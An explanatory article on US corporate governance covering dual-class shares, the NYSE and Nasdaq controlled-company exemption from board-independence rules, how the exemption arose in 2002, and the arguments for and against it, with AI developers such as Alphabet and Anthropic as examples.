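# Founder control, dual-class shares and the controlled-company exemption from board independence rules

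## How shares, votes and board committees work

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq require most companies they list to have a board with a majority of independent directors. Independent directors are, roughly, those with no job, large contract or close family tie at the company. Under the controlled-company exemption, the exchanges waive this requirement when one person, group or other company holds more than half the votes for electing directors. The company must still have a fully independent audit committee, the small group of directors who oversee its accounts.

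Some companies that qualify for the exemption build advanced AI systems. Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, each have a founder who holds most of the votes. The founder of such a company can decide who sits on a board committee that has to judge whether an AI system is safe.

### Electing and removing directors

The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* gives the job of running a company to its board, not its shareholders. Delaware's law matters because many large US companies incorporate there. The board appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Shareholders vote directly on a few matters, such as mergers, and otherwise influence the company by choosing its directors.

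Stockholders normally elect directors once a year. The Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* requires an annual meeting for this purpose, and the sections after it set the default voting rules. Each share carries one vote unless the company's charter, its founding document, says otherwise. The default for electing directors is a plurality, so the candidates with the most votes win the seats even without a majority.

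Suppose nine board seats are open, and a founder with 51% of the votes backs nine candidates while the other shareholders back nine others. Each of the founder's candidates gets 51% and each rival gets at most 49%, so the founder fills all nine seats.

A charter can soften this by allowing cumulative voting, which multiplies each shareholder's votes by the number of seats and lets them cast all those votes for a few candidates. With nine seats, anyone with just over a tenth of the votes could be sure of electing one director, and the 49% in the example could be sure of electing four. But the charter has to provide for cumulative voting, and a founder who shapes the charter before selling shares to the public has little reason to include it.

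Under plurality voting, a board candidate with no opponent can win with a single vote, so large investors have pressed companies to require a majority. Practical Law's *Corporate Governance Standards* (2023), a reference note for lawyers, lists Pfizer, General Electric and Hewlett-Packard among the companies that agreed. A majority requirement does not help public shareholders when the founder holds most of the votes.

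Removal follows the same arithmetic. Holders of a majority of the votes can remove any director, or the whole board, with or without giving a reason. The Delaware Code makes some exceptions:

- A charter or bylaw can divide the board into as many as three groups whose terms end in different years. Shareholders can then remove a director only for cause, unless the charter allows more. If three of nine seats come up each year, a majority holder needs two annual elections to replace most of the board.
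- Cumulative voting protects a director whose supporters have enough votes to elect that director again.
- A charter can give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause.

Under the last exception, the charter can reserve some board seats for a party that owns very little of the company, so different holders can split control of the board.

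### State law, federal law and exchange rules

Delaware sets almost no conditions on who may be a director. A board needs at least one member, each member must be a human being, and the charter or bylaws may add other qualifications. A company could fill its board with the founder's employees and relatives without breaking this part of the law. Directors do owe the company fiduciary duties under state law, which are legal obligations of care and loyalty, but those govern how directors behave in office.

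The independence requirement comes mostly from the stock exchanges. A company listed on the NYSE or Nasdaq must follow that exchange's listing rules and can lose its listing if it breaks them. The rules do not apply to private companies of any size. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, has to approve the exchanges' rules. In December 2024 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's approval of Nasdaq's board diversity rules, according to *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), a comparison of the two exchanges' rules by the law firm Weil.

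Federal law regulates audit committees indirectly, through the stock exchanges. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the SEC adopted Rule 10A-3, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *§ 240.10A-3 Listing standards relating to audit committees*. It requires every exchange to refuse to list companies whose audit committees don't meet the rule's standards. An exchange's rulebook therefore contains both the audit committee requirement and the requirement that a majority of the board be independent. The exchange can choose to relax only the majority requirement, and it needs the SEC's approval to do so.

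The federal government has had less power over votes themselves. For a long time the NYSE required listed companies to give each common share one vote. In the 1980s General Motors planned to issue shares with half a vote each. The exchange held off enforcing its rule and, after two years, asked the SEC for permission to relax it. In July 1988 the SEC wrote a rule that barred exchanges from listing a company that took action to cut its existing shareholders' voting rights. The D.C. Circuit struck that rule down in *The Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1990) because the SEC had regulated a subject that belonged to the states. The court did not decide whether one share, one vote was a good idea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Allows Unequal Voting Rights on Stock* (1990). States generally leave the number of votes per share to the charter, as Delaware's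 default shows.

### What the committees do

A board of nine or twelve people who meet several times a year cannot examine everything together, so it delegates work to committees of its members. Delaware lets a committee use nearly all of the board's powers, to the extent that a board resolution or the bylaws allow. A committee cannot change the bylaws, and it cannot approve or recommend a merger or anything else that the statute reserves for a shareholder vote, apart from the election or removal of directors. A committee's decision can bind the company within those limits, but its authority is delegated, and the board generally sets the terms.

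The listing rules set minimum requirements for three committees, of which the audit committee is the most powerful. Under Rule 10A-3, it hires, pays and oversees the outside accounting firm that checks the company's financial statements, and it settles disagreements between that firm and management. The firm reports directly to the committee. The committee must also give employees a way to raise concerns about the accounts anonymously. It can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay them whatever the committee determines is appropriate. Without this funding requirement, a chief executive could obstruct an unwelcome inquiry by withholding money.

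Under the NYSE's *Listed Company Manual* (2026), the compensation committee approves the goals relevant to the chief executive's pay, evaluates performance against them and sets the amount, either alone or with the other independent directors. It makes recommendations to the board on other senior executives' pay. It too can hire advisers at the company's expense.

The nominating committee finds people qualified to join the board and selects the candidates for the next annual meeting, or recommends them to the full board. It also oversees the evaluation of the board and of management. Nasdaq doesn't require a formal committee and lets a majority of the independent directors choose the candidates instead. At a company with scattered shareholders, this is a powerful job because the board's candidates usually run unopposed, so whoever draws up the list in effect picks the directors. Under NYSE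 rules, the committee need not handle a nomination that someone else has a contractual right to make.

A company that uses the controlled-company exemption does not need a majority of independent directors or independent pay and nominating committees. Neither the NYSE nor Nasdaq requires any company to have a committee on the safety of its products, including AI systems. A board that wants a safety committee creates one under state law and decides what information the committee may see and whether it can block any decisions.

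### Dual-class shares and the wedge

A founder with one-vote shares needs to own more than half of a company to be sure of winning every election. Dual-class shares let the founder do this with a smaller stake. The company's charter creates one class of shares with, say, ten votes each, which the founder keeps, and another with one vote each, which the public buys. A share of either class usually carries the same right to profits.

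Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder holds 91 shares with ten votes each, and the public holds the other 909 with one vote each. The founder has 910 votes to the public's 909, and so can elect the entire board while owning 9.1% of the company.

The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let the founder own a fraction *x* of the equity, all of it in shares with *k* votes, while everyone else holds one-vote shares. The founder's fraction of the votes is then

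*kx* / (*kx* + 1 − *x*).

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *x* of a company's shares, each with *k* votes, and all other shares carry one vote each. The founder has a majority of the votes when *kx* is greater than 1 − *x*, which means *x* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). This threshold is 1/11 (about 9.1%) for ten-vote shares and 1/21 (about 4.8%) for twenty-vote shares.

The gap between a holder's share of the votes and the same holder's share of the company's economic value is the wedge. It follows directly from the formula:

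| Founder's share of equity | Votes, ten-vote shares | Wedge | Votes, twenty-vote shares | Wedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.5% | 29.5 points | 51.3% | 46.3 points |
| 10% | 52.6% | 42.6 points | 69.0% | 59.0 points |
| 25% | 76.9% | 51.9 points | 87.0% | 62.0 points |
| 50% | 90.9% | 40.9 points | 95.2% | 45.2 points |

Critics of dual-class shares worry most about founders who sell down over time. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), who defend the structure in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, illustrate the critics' case with a controller whose equity falls from 51% to 25%. If the founder holds ten-vote shares that drop to one vote each when sold, the founder's votes fall only from 91% to 77%. The founder keeps control but bears a quarter of the cost of a bad decision instead of half. At 10% of the equity, a decision that destroys $100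 million of value costs the founder $10 million, and the founder may still come out ahead if it brings a private advantage worth more than that. Sonnenfeld and Tian answer that scattered ownership has its own danger, a hired manager with no stake and nobody strong enough to object, and that a controller cures it. Both points seem partly right, and the arithmetic doesn't show which matters more at a given company.

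A founder's actual voting power can differ from what the formula gives. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, put Elon Musk's stake in SpaceX at about 42% of the cash flow rights (the claim on the company's profits) and more than 80% of the votes. Under the formula, someone with 42% of the equity and every ten-vote share would have 88% of the votes. Musk has less because a small group of insiders also holds ten-vote shares. A charter can also separate votes from equity completely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the AI developer Anthropic's plan for going public included a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no economic rights.

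### How common the structure is

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, keeps the standard count of US initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies first sell shares to the public. In *Initial Public Offerings*, Ritter (2026) found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in 2025 (48%) had more than one class of shares, as did 22 of the 59 other companies. The combined total was 37 of 90, or 41%, the highest percentage for any year in a table that starts in 1980. From 1980 through 2024, the figure was 10%.

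One year with 90 offerings is a small sample, and the proportion had been only 22% in 2024, but the longer trend is clearer. Adams and Ferreira start from Ritter's data but exclude some companies, including those whose insiders hold their economic stake through a partnership. They still find a rise from about 10% of offerings in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. Companies that use the structure tend to be large, so it is even more common when measured by market value. In 2025, dual-class companies made up close to 95% of the market value of all technology IPOs.

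None of these figures is a count of controlled companies. A founder with ten-vote shares may own too few of them to hold a majority of the votes, and a company with a single class of shares has a controller if one holder owns 51% of it. The controller need not be a founder. When Intel sold shares in its subsidiary Mobileye in 2022, it kept all of the ten-vote shares and roughly 99% of the votes.

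When one holder has a majority of the votes, the voting rules can undermine the independence that the committee rules are meant to protect. An audit committee can have three independent members, its own lawyers and the power to dismiss the auditor, and the board could give a safety committee comparable powers. But the controlling holder elects those directors and can replace them, unless the charter gives someone else the right to fill their seats.

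## What counts as a controlled company

Under section 303A.00 of the NYSE's manual, a listed company is a controlled company when an individual, a group or another company holds more than 50% of the voting power for electing directors. Nasdaq uses the same test.

The founder in the earlier example, with 91 ten-vote shares, has 910 of 1,819 votes, or 50.03%, so the company qualifies. If the founder sells one share and it drops to one vote on sale, the founder has 900 votes and the other shareholders have 910, so the company no longer qualifies. Exactly 50% would not be enough either.

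The test for a controlled company counts only votes for directors. An older version of the NYSE rule, reprinted in an SEC notice, referred to more than half of "the voting power" without mentioning elections. The two wordings lead to the same result at most companies, because the same shares vote on everything, but the results can differ when a charter lets one class of shares fill particular board seats.

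Nasdaq's definition of a controlled company is now in Rule 5615(a)(7), though many filings and articles cite its former location, Rule 5615(c). The SEC approved the move in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Order Granting Approval* (2024).

### When several holders count as a group

The NYSE's rule does not define a group. Nasdaq's official guidance on the exemption, IM-5615-5, requires the holders to have publicly filed a notice that they are acting as a group. One such notice is a Schedule 13D, on which large shareholders report their holdings and intentions to the SEC. Two founders who have voted the same way for years do not count as a group under Nasdaq's guidance unless they have made such a filing.

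Groups are usually formed by contract. Morrison Foerster's *EGC Corporate Governance Practices* (2018), a law firm's survey of newly public companies, notes that a group's total can include shares covered by agreements on voting in director elections. In one such agreement, excerpted in Law Insider's *Common use of Controlled Company Clause in Contracts*, the stockholders state that they are acting as a group so that the company remains a controlled company under NYSE rules.

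Shareholders can deliberately create a controlled company without buying more shares, by agreeing to vote together. Suppose one investor has 30% of the votes and another has 25%. Neither can be sure of electing the board alone, and the exchange's independence requirements apply in full. If they sign an agreement to vote together for directors and make the necessary filing, the company can drop its independent majority. The agreement limits each investor's freedom to vote against the other.

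### What the exemption waives

Weil's comparison of the two exchanges' rules gives the position for a controlled company as follows:

| Requirement | NYSE | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of independent directors | Waived | Waived |
| Independent compensation committee | Waived | Waived |
| Independent choice of board candidates | Waived | Waived |
| Independent audit committee of at least three | Applies | Applies |
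| Regular board sessions without management | Applies | Applies |
| Internal audit function | Applies | No such rule for any company |

Nasdaq and the NYSE have slightly different rules for executive sessions, which are meetings held without management. Nasdaq requires the independent directors to meet on their own and expects them to do so at least twice a year. The NYSE requires the non-management directors to meet. This group may include people who fail the independence tests, such as an executive's sister, and if it does, the independent directors must also meet alone at least once a year.

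A controlled company with nine directors could have three independent ones, all on the audit committee, and six who work for the founder. Only those three would attend the independent directors' private sessions. They could discuss the chief executive there, but the other six could outvote them on any full-board decision.

Those three directors might also have to review the controller's dealings with the company. Both exchanges require the audit committee, or another independent body of the board, to review transactions between the company and its insiders for conflicts of interest. On the NYSE, this review must happen before the transaction, and the reviewers must prohibit any deal they find inconsistent with the interests of the company and its shareholders. A board with no other independent committee will normally give this job to the audit committee.

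A company going public can phase in an independent audit committee. It needs one independent member by the day it lists, a majority within 90 days of the date its registration statement takes effect, and a fully independent committee within a year of that date. The committee can also start with a single member, as long as it has three within a year of listing. These allowances apply to every company making an IPO, whether or not it has a controller.

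A company's board can lack an independent majority even if no one controls the company. The NYSE gives limited partnerships and companies in bankruptcy the same three waivers that controlled companies get, and it lets foreign companies follow most of their home country's governance practices instead of NYSE rules.

### Choosing whether to use it

The exemption is optional for companies that qualify, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*, and the NYSE's rule lets them take any or all of the waivers. For example, a company might keep an independent majority on its board but put its founder on the nominating committee, or it might keep all its committees independent and fill the remaining board seats with executives.

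A company that uses any of the waivers must disclose this under Item 407(a) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what public companies report. It must name the exemption and explain why it believes it qualifies. The NYSE once had its own disclosure requirement for controlled companies but replaced it with the federal one in amendments that the SEC (2009) approved. The disclosure appears in the annual report or in the proxy statement, which companies send shareholders before the annual meeting.

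Under Nasdaq's guidance, a controlled company that doesn't use the exemption need not make any special disclosure about its status. A list of controlled companies compiled from such disclosures will therefore miss some companies in which one holder has most of the votes.

The exchange cannot enforce independence that a controlled company has adopted voluntarily. If such a company replaces the members of its independent nominating committee with the founder's colleagues, it breaks no listing rule as long as the founder still has a majority of the votes. According to Morrison Foerster, a company elects controlled status in its initial listing application, but the NYSE's rule ties the waivers to the majority itself, sets no deadline for using them and requires no vote of the public shareholders. A company that wants its promise to last has to put it somewhere harder to change, such as its charter,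 though a founder with enough votes may be able to amend the charter with the board's agreement.

### When control ends

A company can lose controlled status because the founder sells or gives away shares, because it issues new ones, or because a voting agreement expires. Both exchanges then give it up to a year to comply. Suppose a founder's votes fall below half on March 1, 2027:

- By March 1, 2027, the compensation and nominating committees must each have at least one independent member.
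- By May 30, 90 days later, a majority of each committee must be independent.
- By March 1, 2028, both committees must be fully independent, and so must a majority of the board.

The company gets no extra time to meet the audit committee requirements, because the exemption never covered them. On the NYSE, the company must also publish the charters of the other two committees by the day control ends.

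If the company started with three independent directors out of nine, it needs five by the final date. It can replace two of the others or, if nobody will leave, add four independent directors, for a total of seven out of thirteen. Companies that fully use the exemption may therefore have to recruit several directors, and the founder, who may still hold 49% of the votes, will have a large say in who is chosen.

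A company that stops being controlled has one year to comply with Nasdaq's board independence rules. The SEC's 2024 order settled that the year starts on the date the company stops being controlled. Nasdaq normally gives a company extra time to return to compliance when an independent director dies or resigns, but the order confirms that a company cannot use this time to extend the year. If the year ends and the company has never complied, Nasdaq's staff will issue a delisting letter. A company that complied during the year and then lost an independent director can still get the extra time, counted from the date of the loss.

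### The same exemption in a federal statute

The controlled-company exemption began as an exchange rule. Congress later wrote a version of it into section 10C of the Securities Exchange Act, which the Dodd-Frank Act added in 2010. Like the audit committee provision of 2002, section 10C sets its standards for compensation committees through the exchanges' listing rules.

When exchanges define independence for the committee's members, they must consider where a director's income comes from, including consulting fees from the company, and whether the director is affiliated with the company. Before hiring a pay consultant or lawyer, the committee must consider whether that adviser is independent. The SEC (2012) published the NYSE's proposal to add these standards to its listing rules, and companies had until 2014 to meet the new test for members.

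Section 10C(g) exempts controlled companies from all of this. It defines a controlled company as a listed company in which an individual, a group or another issuer of securities has more than 50% of the voting power in board elections. This definition is close to the exchanges' own. The SEC repeated the exemption in Rule 10C-1, which implements the section.

The statute makes the exemption for pay committees harder to remove than the one for the board as a whole. The NYSE could propose to end both, and the SEC could approve, because section 10C sets only a minimum. But if the exchanges prefer to keep the pay committee exemption, the SEC cannot use section 10C to override them, and only Congress can change that. Section 10C also shows that Congress knew how to exempt controlled companies when it wanted to, which it had not done in the audit committee provision of 2002.

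### Alphabet's two founders

Alphabet, the owner of Google and a leading AI developer, is listed on Nasdaq and has three classes of shares. Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares have ten and Class C shares have none. Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026), issued for a share sale in June, gives the Class B shares 58.83% of the votes after the sale. Other insiders hold some of these shares, so the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have less than this. Together they had about 52.7% of the votes at the annual meeting that month. A shareholder proposal reproduced in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a page from the investor network PRI, put their combined vote at 52%.

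Neither founder has a majority alone, so whether Alphabet meets Nasdaq's definition depends on whether Page and Brin are a group. Under IM-5615-5, that depends on a public filing that they are acting together, whatever their combined share of the vote. This makes some sense, because if the founders disagreed over a board candidate, the other shareholders would decide the election, which could never happen with one founder holding 52.7%.

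For now the question has little effect on Alphabet's board, because the company already meets every requirement that the exemption would waive. In its proxy statement, Alphabet (2026) counts seven of its ten directors as independent, all except Page, Brin and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Only independent directors sit on its audit, compensation and governance committees, and on a risk and compliance committee that the board set up in October 2025.

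If the founders wanted a board without an independent majority, Alphabet could make that change and stay listed if a filing had established them as a group. Nasdaq could eventually delist the company if it made the change without such a filing.

The founders could also lose their joint majority, and selling their own shares would shrink it much faster than Alphabet issuing new ones. A Class B share becomes a one-vote Class A share when its owner sells it. Alphabet has about 14.2 billion votes. If all of the founders' votes come from Class B shares, selling roughly 70 million of them, worth about $25 billion at the June price, would reduce the pair's share of the vote to half. Alphabet would have to issue about 770 million Class A shares, worth more than $270 billion, to have the same effect. It can also raise money without affecting the founders' votes by issuing Class C shares, which have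 no vote. Half of the shares in the June sale, which raised about $18 billion, were Class C.

### Control that the definition misses

A company whose founder holds 49% of the votes does not meet the definition, so it must have a majority of independent directors and independent committees. But the founder will still win almost any contested election, because some shareholders never vote. If holders of 90% of the votes take part, anyone with more than 45% of all votes casts a majority. At the genetic-testing company 23andMe, the founder held about 49% of the votes when all seven independent directors resigned in 2024.

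Under Delaware law, a shareholder can control a company with well under half of the votes, which is below the exchanges' threshold. In 2024 a Delaware judge found that Musk, with about 22%, had controlled Tesla when its board approved his pay. A company can therefore have a controller under Delaware law while its exchange still requires a majority of independent directors.

A company can also meet the definition when its controlling holder has less power than the word "controlled" suggests. With cumulative voting, public shareholders can fill four of nine board seats even when a founder has 51% of the votes, and the company still qualifies for the whole exemption.

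The definition is hardest to apply when different holders elect different directors. Suppose a trust holds a special class of shares that elects five of nine directors, while a founder holds 70% of the ordinary shares, which elect the other four and vote on everything else. The founder has most of the votes in the ordinary sense and would easily have met the NYSE's older wording. The current wording refers to voting power for electing directors, so it seems to make the trust the controlling holder because the trust elects most of the board, but the rule has no formula for adding up votes cast by different classes for different seats.

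A smaller difficulty is that neither the exchanges' rules nor section 10C mentions trusts or foundations. The exchanges' rules refer to an individual, a group or another company, and section 10C refers to another issuer. A trust could probably count as a company under the exchanges' rules, but it is less clear that a trust with no securities of its own is an issuer. Anthropic, which divides votes between a trust and other holders, raises a version of this problem. A company in this position that wants to use the exemption has to decide who its controller is, because Item 407(a) requires it to explain why it qualifies.

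## Why exchanges exempt controlled companies

The exemption dates from 2002, when the NYSE and Nasdaq rewrote their governance rules after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom. The official record contains very little argument for it. Nasdaq gave a one-sentence reason, and the SEC approved the exemption without adding another.

### How the exemption arose

In February 2002 the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, asked the exchanges to review their governance standards. An NYSE committee recommended in June that every listed company have a majority of independent directors. That summer the exchange changed the committee's draft to exempt majority-held companies, according to PLANSPONSOR's *NYSE OKs Standards; Forwards to SEC*.

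NYSE's *Corporate Governance Rule Proposals*, filed with the SEC in August 2002, put the exemption in a comment beneath the new rule requiring a majority of independent directors. The comment defined which companies qualified, required disclosure and kept the audit committee independent. The NYSE didn't explain there why these companies should be excused, though it noted in a footnote that the exemption would affect only a small percentage of listed companies.

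The NYSE revised its proposal the following April and moved the exemption into a list of exceptions. The list, as reprinted in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2003), gave no reason for exempting controlled companies, though it did give reasons for some of the other exceptions: limited partnerships and bankrupt companies had "unique attributes", and federal law already regulated closed-end funds heavily.

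Nasdaq, which filed its own proposal in October 2002, did justify the exemption, on the grounds that ownership gives majority shareholders, including parent companies, the right to select directors and control certain key decisions, such as executives' pay. This summary of Nasdaq's reasoning comes from Cascade Investment (2003), the private investment firm of Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, in a letter objecting to the exemption.

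The two exchanges' proposals drew 90 comment letters, but the SEC cited only four organizations on the controlled-company exemption. The National Venture Capital Association supported it. People's Bank asked Nasdaq to confirm that a controlled company that didn't use the exemption would not have to make any special disclosure. The International Corporate Governance Network, an investors' group, objected that the NYSE's version would disenfranchise minority shareholders.

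Cascade accepted the exemption for a holder with most of the votes and most of the equity, but wanted the exchanges to refuse it to anyone who had only the votes. Its example was Adelphia, a cable company whose founding family, the Rigases, held 12.5% of the equity but could elect eight of the nine directors. In July 2002 the SEC had accused members of the family of using company money to buy shares, timber rights and luxury condominiums for themselves, and to build a $12.8 million golf course.

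Cascade also argued that the exemption would violate the Securities Exchange Act, which forbids exchange rules that discriminate unfairly among companies. It said the exemption would let some companies skip a safeguard that the exchanges considered necessary for nearly all others. The firm repeated the argument in a second letter on October 31, 2003.

The SEC approved both sets of rules four days later, in Release 34-48745. It found in general terms that they did not permit unfair discrimination. In its discussion, it gave at least a brief reason for exempting investment funds, passive trusts, partnerships, bankrupt companies, cooperatives and foreign companies, but it did not discuss controlled companies. It summarized only comment letters received by October 13, so it left out Cascade's second letter.

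### The argument in four premises

Nasdaq's sentence is too short to carry the whole case, but a defender of the exemption can build a fuller one from four premises:

1. Whoever holds most of the votes is entitled to choose the directors.
2. Independence rules exist to restrain managers where ownership is scattered, and a large owner can restrain them without help.
3. Other law protects public shareholders against the controller.
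4. Investors know the terms when they buy, and pay less for shares whose terms they dislike.

Two hypothetical companies make the reasons for the exemption easier to test. In the first, a parent company holds 80% of a subsidiary's equity and 80% of its votes, and employs a chief executive to run it. In the second, the founder is the chief executive and holds 12% of the equity and 60% of the votes. Both companies qualify for the exemption.

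| | Parent company | Founder-CEO |
|---|---|---|
| Share of equity | 80% | 12% |
| Share of votes | 80% | 60% |
| Wedge | None | 48 points |
| Controller's share of a $100 million loss | $80 million | $12 million |
| Controller's net gain from taking $100 million out of the company | $20 million | $88 million |
| Who runs the company | An executive the parent can dismiss | The founder |

A controller who takes $100 million from the company gains all of it but bears only part of the loss as a shareholder. As the last two rows show, even the parent comes out $20 million ahead, and the founder comes out $88 million ahead, both at the public shareholders' expense.

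### The right to choose directors

Both controllers can win any ordinary election, and in that sense they clearly have the right to choose the board, but it is less clear that an independence rule would take that right away. In its October letter, Cascade Investment (2003) argued that the rule only sets a minimum qualification for most seats, which is that the director has no close tie to the company. The controller can still elect anyone who meets it. Delaware also limits the choice by requiring directors to be human beings, and nobody thinks that requirement disenfranchises a majority holder.

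The reply is a good objection to the waiver for the board but a weaker one to the waiver for the nominating committee. The nominating rule governs who chooses the candidates as well as who may serve. If the subsidiary's parent disliked the committee's list, it could nominate its own candidates and elect all of them. The committee would have to guess what the parent wanted or propose candidates who would lose.

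Requiring a majority of independent directors would also harm a parent more than Cascade's letter suggests. Under the NYSE definition approved in 2003, a tie to "the company" includes a tie to a parent in the same consolidated group. The parent's executives therefore don't count as independent, and without the exemption they could hold only a minority of the board seats at a business where the parent bears 80% of every loss.

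The founder would give up less, because the NYSE's independence test is based on a director's ties to the company and its management. A longtime friend with no job or contract there might pass. A founder with many friends and acquaintances could fill five of nine board seats with sympathetic people and still comply with the majority-independence rule.

Nasdaq based the right to choose directors on ownership, a rationale that fits the parent company exactly. The founder, however, owns 12% of the company and holds 60% of the votes. The extra 48 points come from a charter that the founder's side wrote and later investors accepted by buying shares, so the founder's right to choose directors depends on how valid that acceptance was.

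### Owners as monitors

Shareholders with small stakes have little incentive to monitor managers. Someone who owns 0.1% of a company and spends $1 million investigating its chief executive gets back only $1,000 of every $1 million the investigation saves, so it must save $1 billion to pay for itself. A parent company that owns 80% breaks even at $1.25 million, and it has the votes to act on what it finds.

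There is a good case that an independent board substitutes for a controlling owner, so a company that has such an owner doesn't need an independent board. Some commenters on the 2003 rules made similar arguments. Bonnie Wachtel, the chief executive of Wachtel & Co., told the SEC that directors who own more than 20% of a company are the most independent of management, because they have a stake apart from their directors' pay. Nasdaq's original proposal would have let an officer who held 20% or more of the stock sit on the nominating committee in some circumstances. Nasdaq dropped that provision in October 2003 and kept the exemption for majority holders.

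These arguments do not fit a founder-CEO, because the large shareholder who is supposed to watch the manager is also the manager. A founder with 60% of the votes will not use them to remove themselves as CEO.

The difference between a parent company and a founder as controlling shareholder is clearest in executive pay. The SEC approved independent pay committees because directors independent of management are more likely to judge a chief executive impartially. When a parent sets the pay of its subsidiary's chief executive, it is spending mostly its own money on someone else. When a founder's appointees award the founder $100 million, the founder bears 12% of the cost as a shareholder and ends up $88 million better off. Nasdaq's rationale for the exemption named executive pay as a decision that belongs to the majority holder, but this makes very little sense when the holder is a founder receiving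 the pay, though it does make sense for a parent.

The monitoring argument does not seem to justify exempting a company whose founder holds 12% of the equity but a majority of the votes. In a company worth $50 billion, that stake is worth $6 billion, far more than most hired executives ever own, and it should make the founder care a great deal about the share price. But the founder would have the same incentive with ordinary one-vote shares and only 12% of the votes, and both exchanges would then require a majority of independent directors. The exchanges drop that requirement when extra votes make the founder nearly impossible to remove.

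In its 2002 commentary, the NYSE wrote that independent directors would improve oversight and reduce the chance of damaging conflicts of interest. A large owner can provide the oversight but tends to bring conflicts of its own. For example, a parent company may trade with its subsidiary every week, and it gains whenever the subsidiary overpays. The exemption therefore relies on some other protection against conflicts, even when the controlling shareholder is a parent company.

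### Protection from other law

State law gives public shareholders some protection. Controllers owe them fiduciary duties, and when a controller is on both sides of a deal, a Delaware court can demand proof that the terms and the process were fair. The controller can avoid that review by getting approval from a special committee of independent directors or from the public shareholders. Since a 2025 change in Delaware law, one of the two approvals is enough for most deals, where the courts had previously asked for both. A deal that buys out the public shareholders still needs both.

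This protection depends on independent directors. At a company that uses every waiver, the three audit committee members may be the only directors qualified to serve on a special committee.

Fiduciary law also protects public shareholders against only some kinds of loss. Courts generally refuse to second-guess an honest business decision by a board with no conflict of interest. If the founder spends $10 billion on a product that nobody wants and takes no side benefit, public shareholders lose $8.8 billion and usually have no claim. An independent board might have stopped the spending halfway.

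Disclosure law is the remaining safeguard, but a company can evade it. According to the SEC's 2002 complaint, as quoted by Cascade Investment, Adelphia had concealed the family's dealings since at least 1998. Shareholders couldn't sue over transactions they didn't know about. Independent directors might not have caught what the disclosure rules missed, since the majority requirement concerns only who sits on the board, and independent directors can be deceived too.

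Other law gives real but incomplete protection against self-dealing and almost none against bad judgment. This may be enough in the case of a parent company, because the parent bears most of the losses from its own bad judgment.

### Disclosure and price

If investors know that a founder will control the company, they can pay less for its shares. Suppose they think a company is worth $10 billion with an ordinary board and $9 billion under the founder's control. They will pay a price based on $9 billion, and the founder and early backers will bear the $1 billion difference when they sell. A founder who still insists on control must value it more than the money it costs. On this view, nobody has cheated the public shareholders, and an exchange has no reason to interfere.

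The argument that a lower share price compensates investors for accepting a controlling shareholder is serious, and it doesn't require every buyer to read the charter. An index fund buys whatever is in the index, but it pays a price set by more attentive investors, so it gets the discount too.

Cascade answered that the argument would justify exempting every company, since investors can also decline to buy shares in a company with scattered owners and a board full of the chief executive's friends. The exchanges adopted an independence rule, so they must have thought that disclosure and pricing were not enough. Anyone defending the exemption therefore has to explain why pricing works better when there is a controller. The usual explanation is that a large owner watches the managers, but this doesn't apply when the controlling owner is a founder who runs the company.

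Another difficulty is that the discount restrains the founder only when the company sells shares. Ten years later, a founder considering a wasteful project bears 12% of the loss and faces no new buyers unless the company needs to raise money again. Investors may have foreseen this and paid a price that, on average, compensated them for the waste they expected, but this doesn't stop the founder from wasting the money.

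Investors also price shares based on the governance they can see. A controlled company can drop its independent majority after listing, so careful investors will place little value on a promise to keep one from the start, which hurts founders who intend to keep that promise.

### A vision that investors cannot assess

Most of these objections treat control as a way for the founder to take something from other shareholders. In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), the law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani argue instead that entrepreneurs want control to carry out a plan they sincerely believe will beat the market. Investors may be unable to judge the plan, because the entrepreneur knows things that are hard to convey or because the two sides disagree. If investors could stop a plan whenever they lost confidence in it, some of the best plans would never be finished.

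An example with invented numbers shows how this could help everyone. A project has had three bad years. The company can close it and recover $80 million, or continue and end up with either $300 million or nothing. Continuing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 80/300, or about 27%. Investors put the chance at 20%, which makes continuing worth $60 million, so they want to close the project. The founder puts the chance at 60%, which makes continuing worth $180 million, but cannot prove that this estimate is right.

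If the founder has control, the project continues. If it succeeds, the founder receives $36 million from a 12% stake and the other shareholders get $264 million. Goshen and Hamdani argue that all shareholders share these gains in proportion to their holdings, unlike the benefits of a golf course. Even if founders this confident succeed only 40% of the time, letting them continue yields $120 million on average, compared with $80 million from closing the project.

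Overconfident founders also feel sure. If the true rate is 20%, control yields $60 million on average instead of $80 million, and investors can't easily tell which kind of founder they have. The theory explains how founder control could be valuable, but how often it is remains an empirical question.

It also gives the founder-CEO a better defense than the monitoring argument does. Independent directors could dismiss the founder as chief executive, or cut off the project's funding, before the founder could replace them, especially if they serve staggered terms. A founder who worries about this has a sincere reason to want a board without an independent majority.

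Giving founders control so they can carry out their vision justifies only part of the exemption. A founder can carry out a vision without having their own appointees set their pay. Goshen and Hamdani want the law to balance the controller's freedom in business decisions against protection for minority shareholders, and they don't defend self-dealing. Their theory supports the waiver for the board as a whole, but offers less support for the nominating committee waiver and almost none for the pay committee waiver.

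### How the case weakens with time and a shrinking stake

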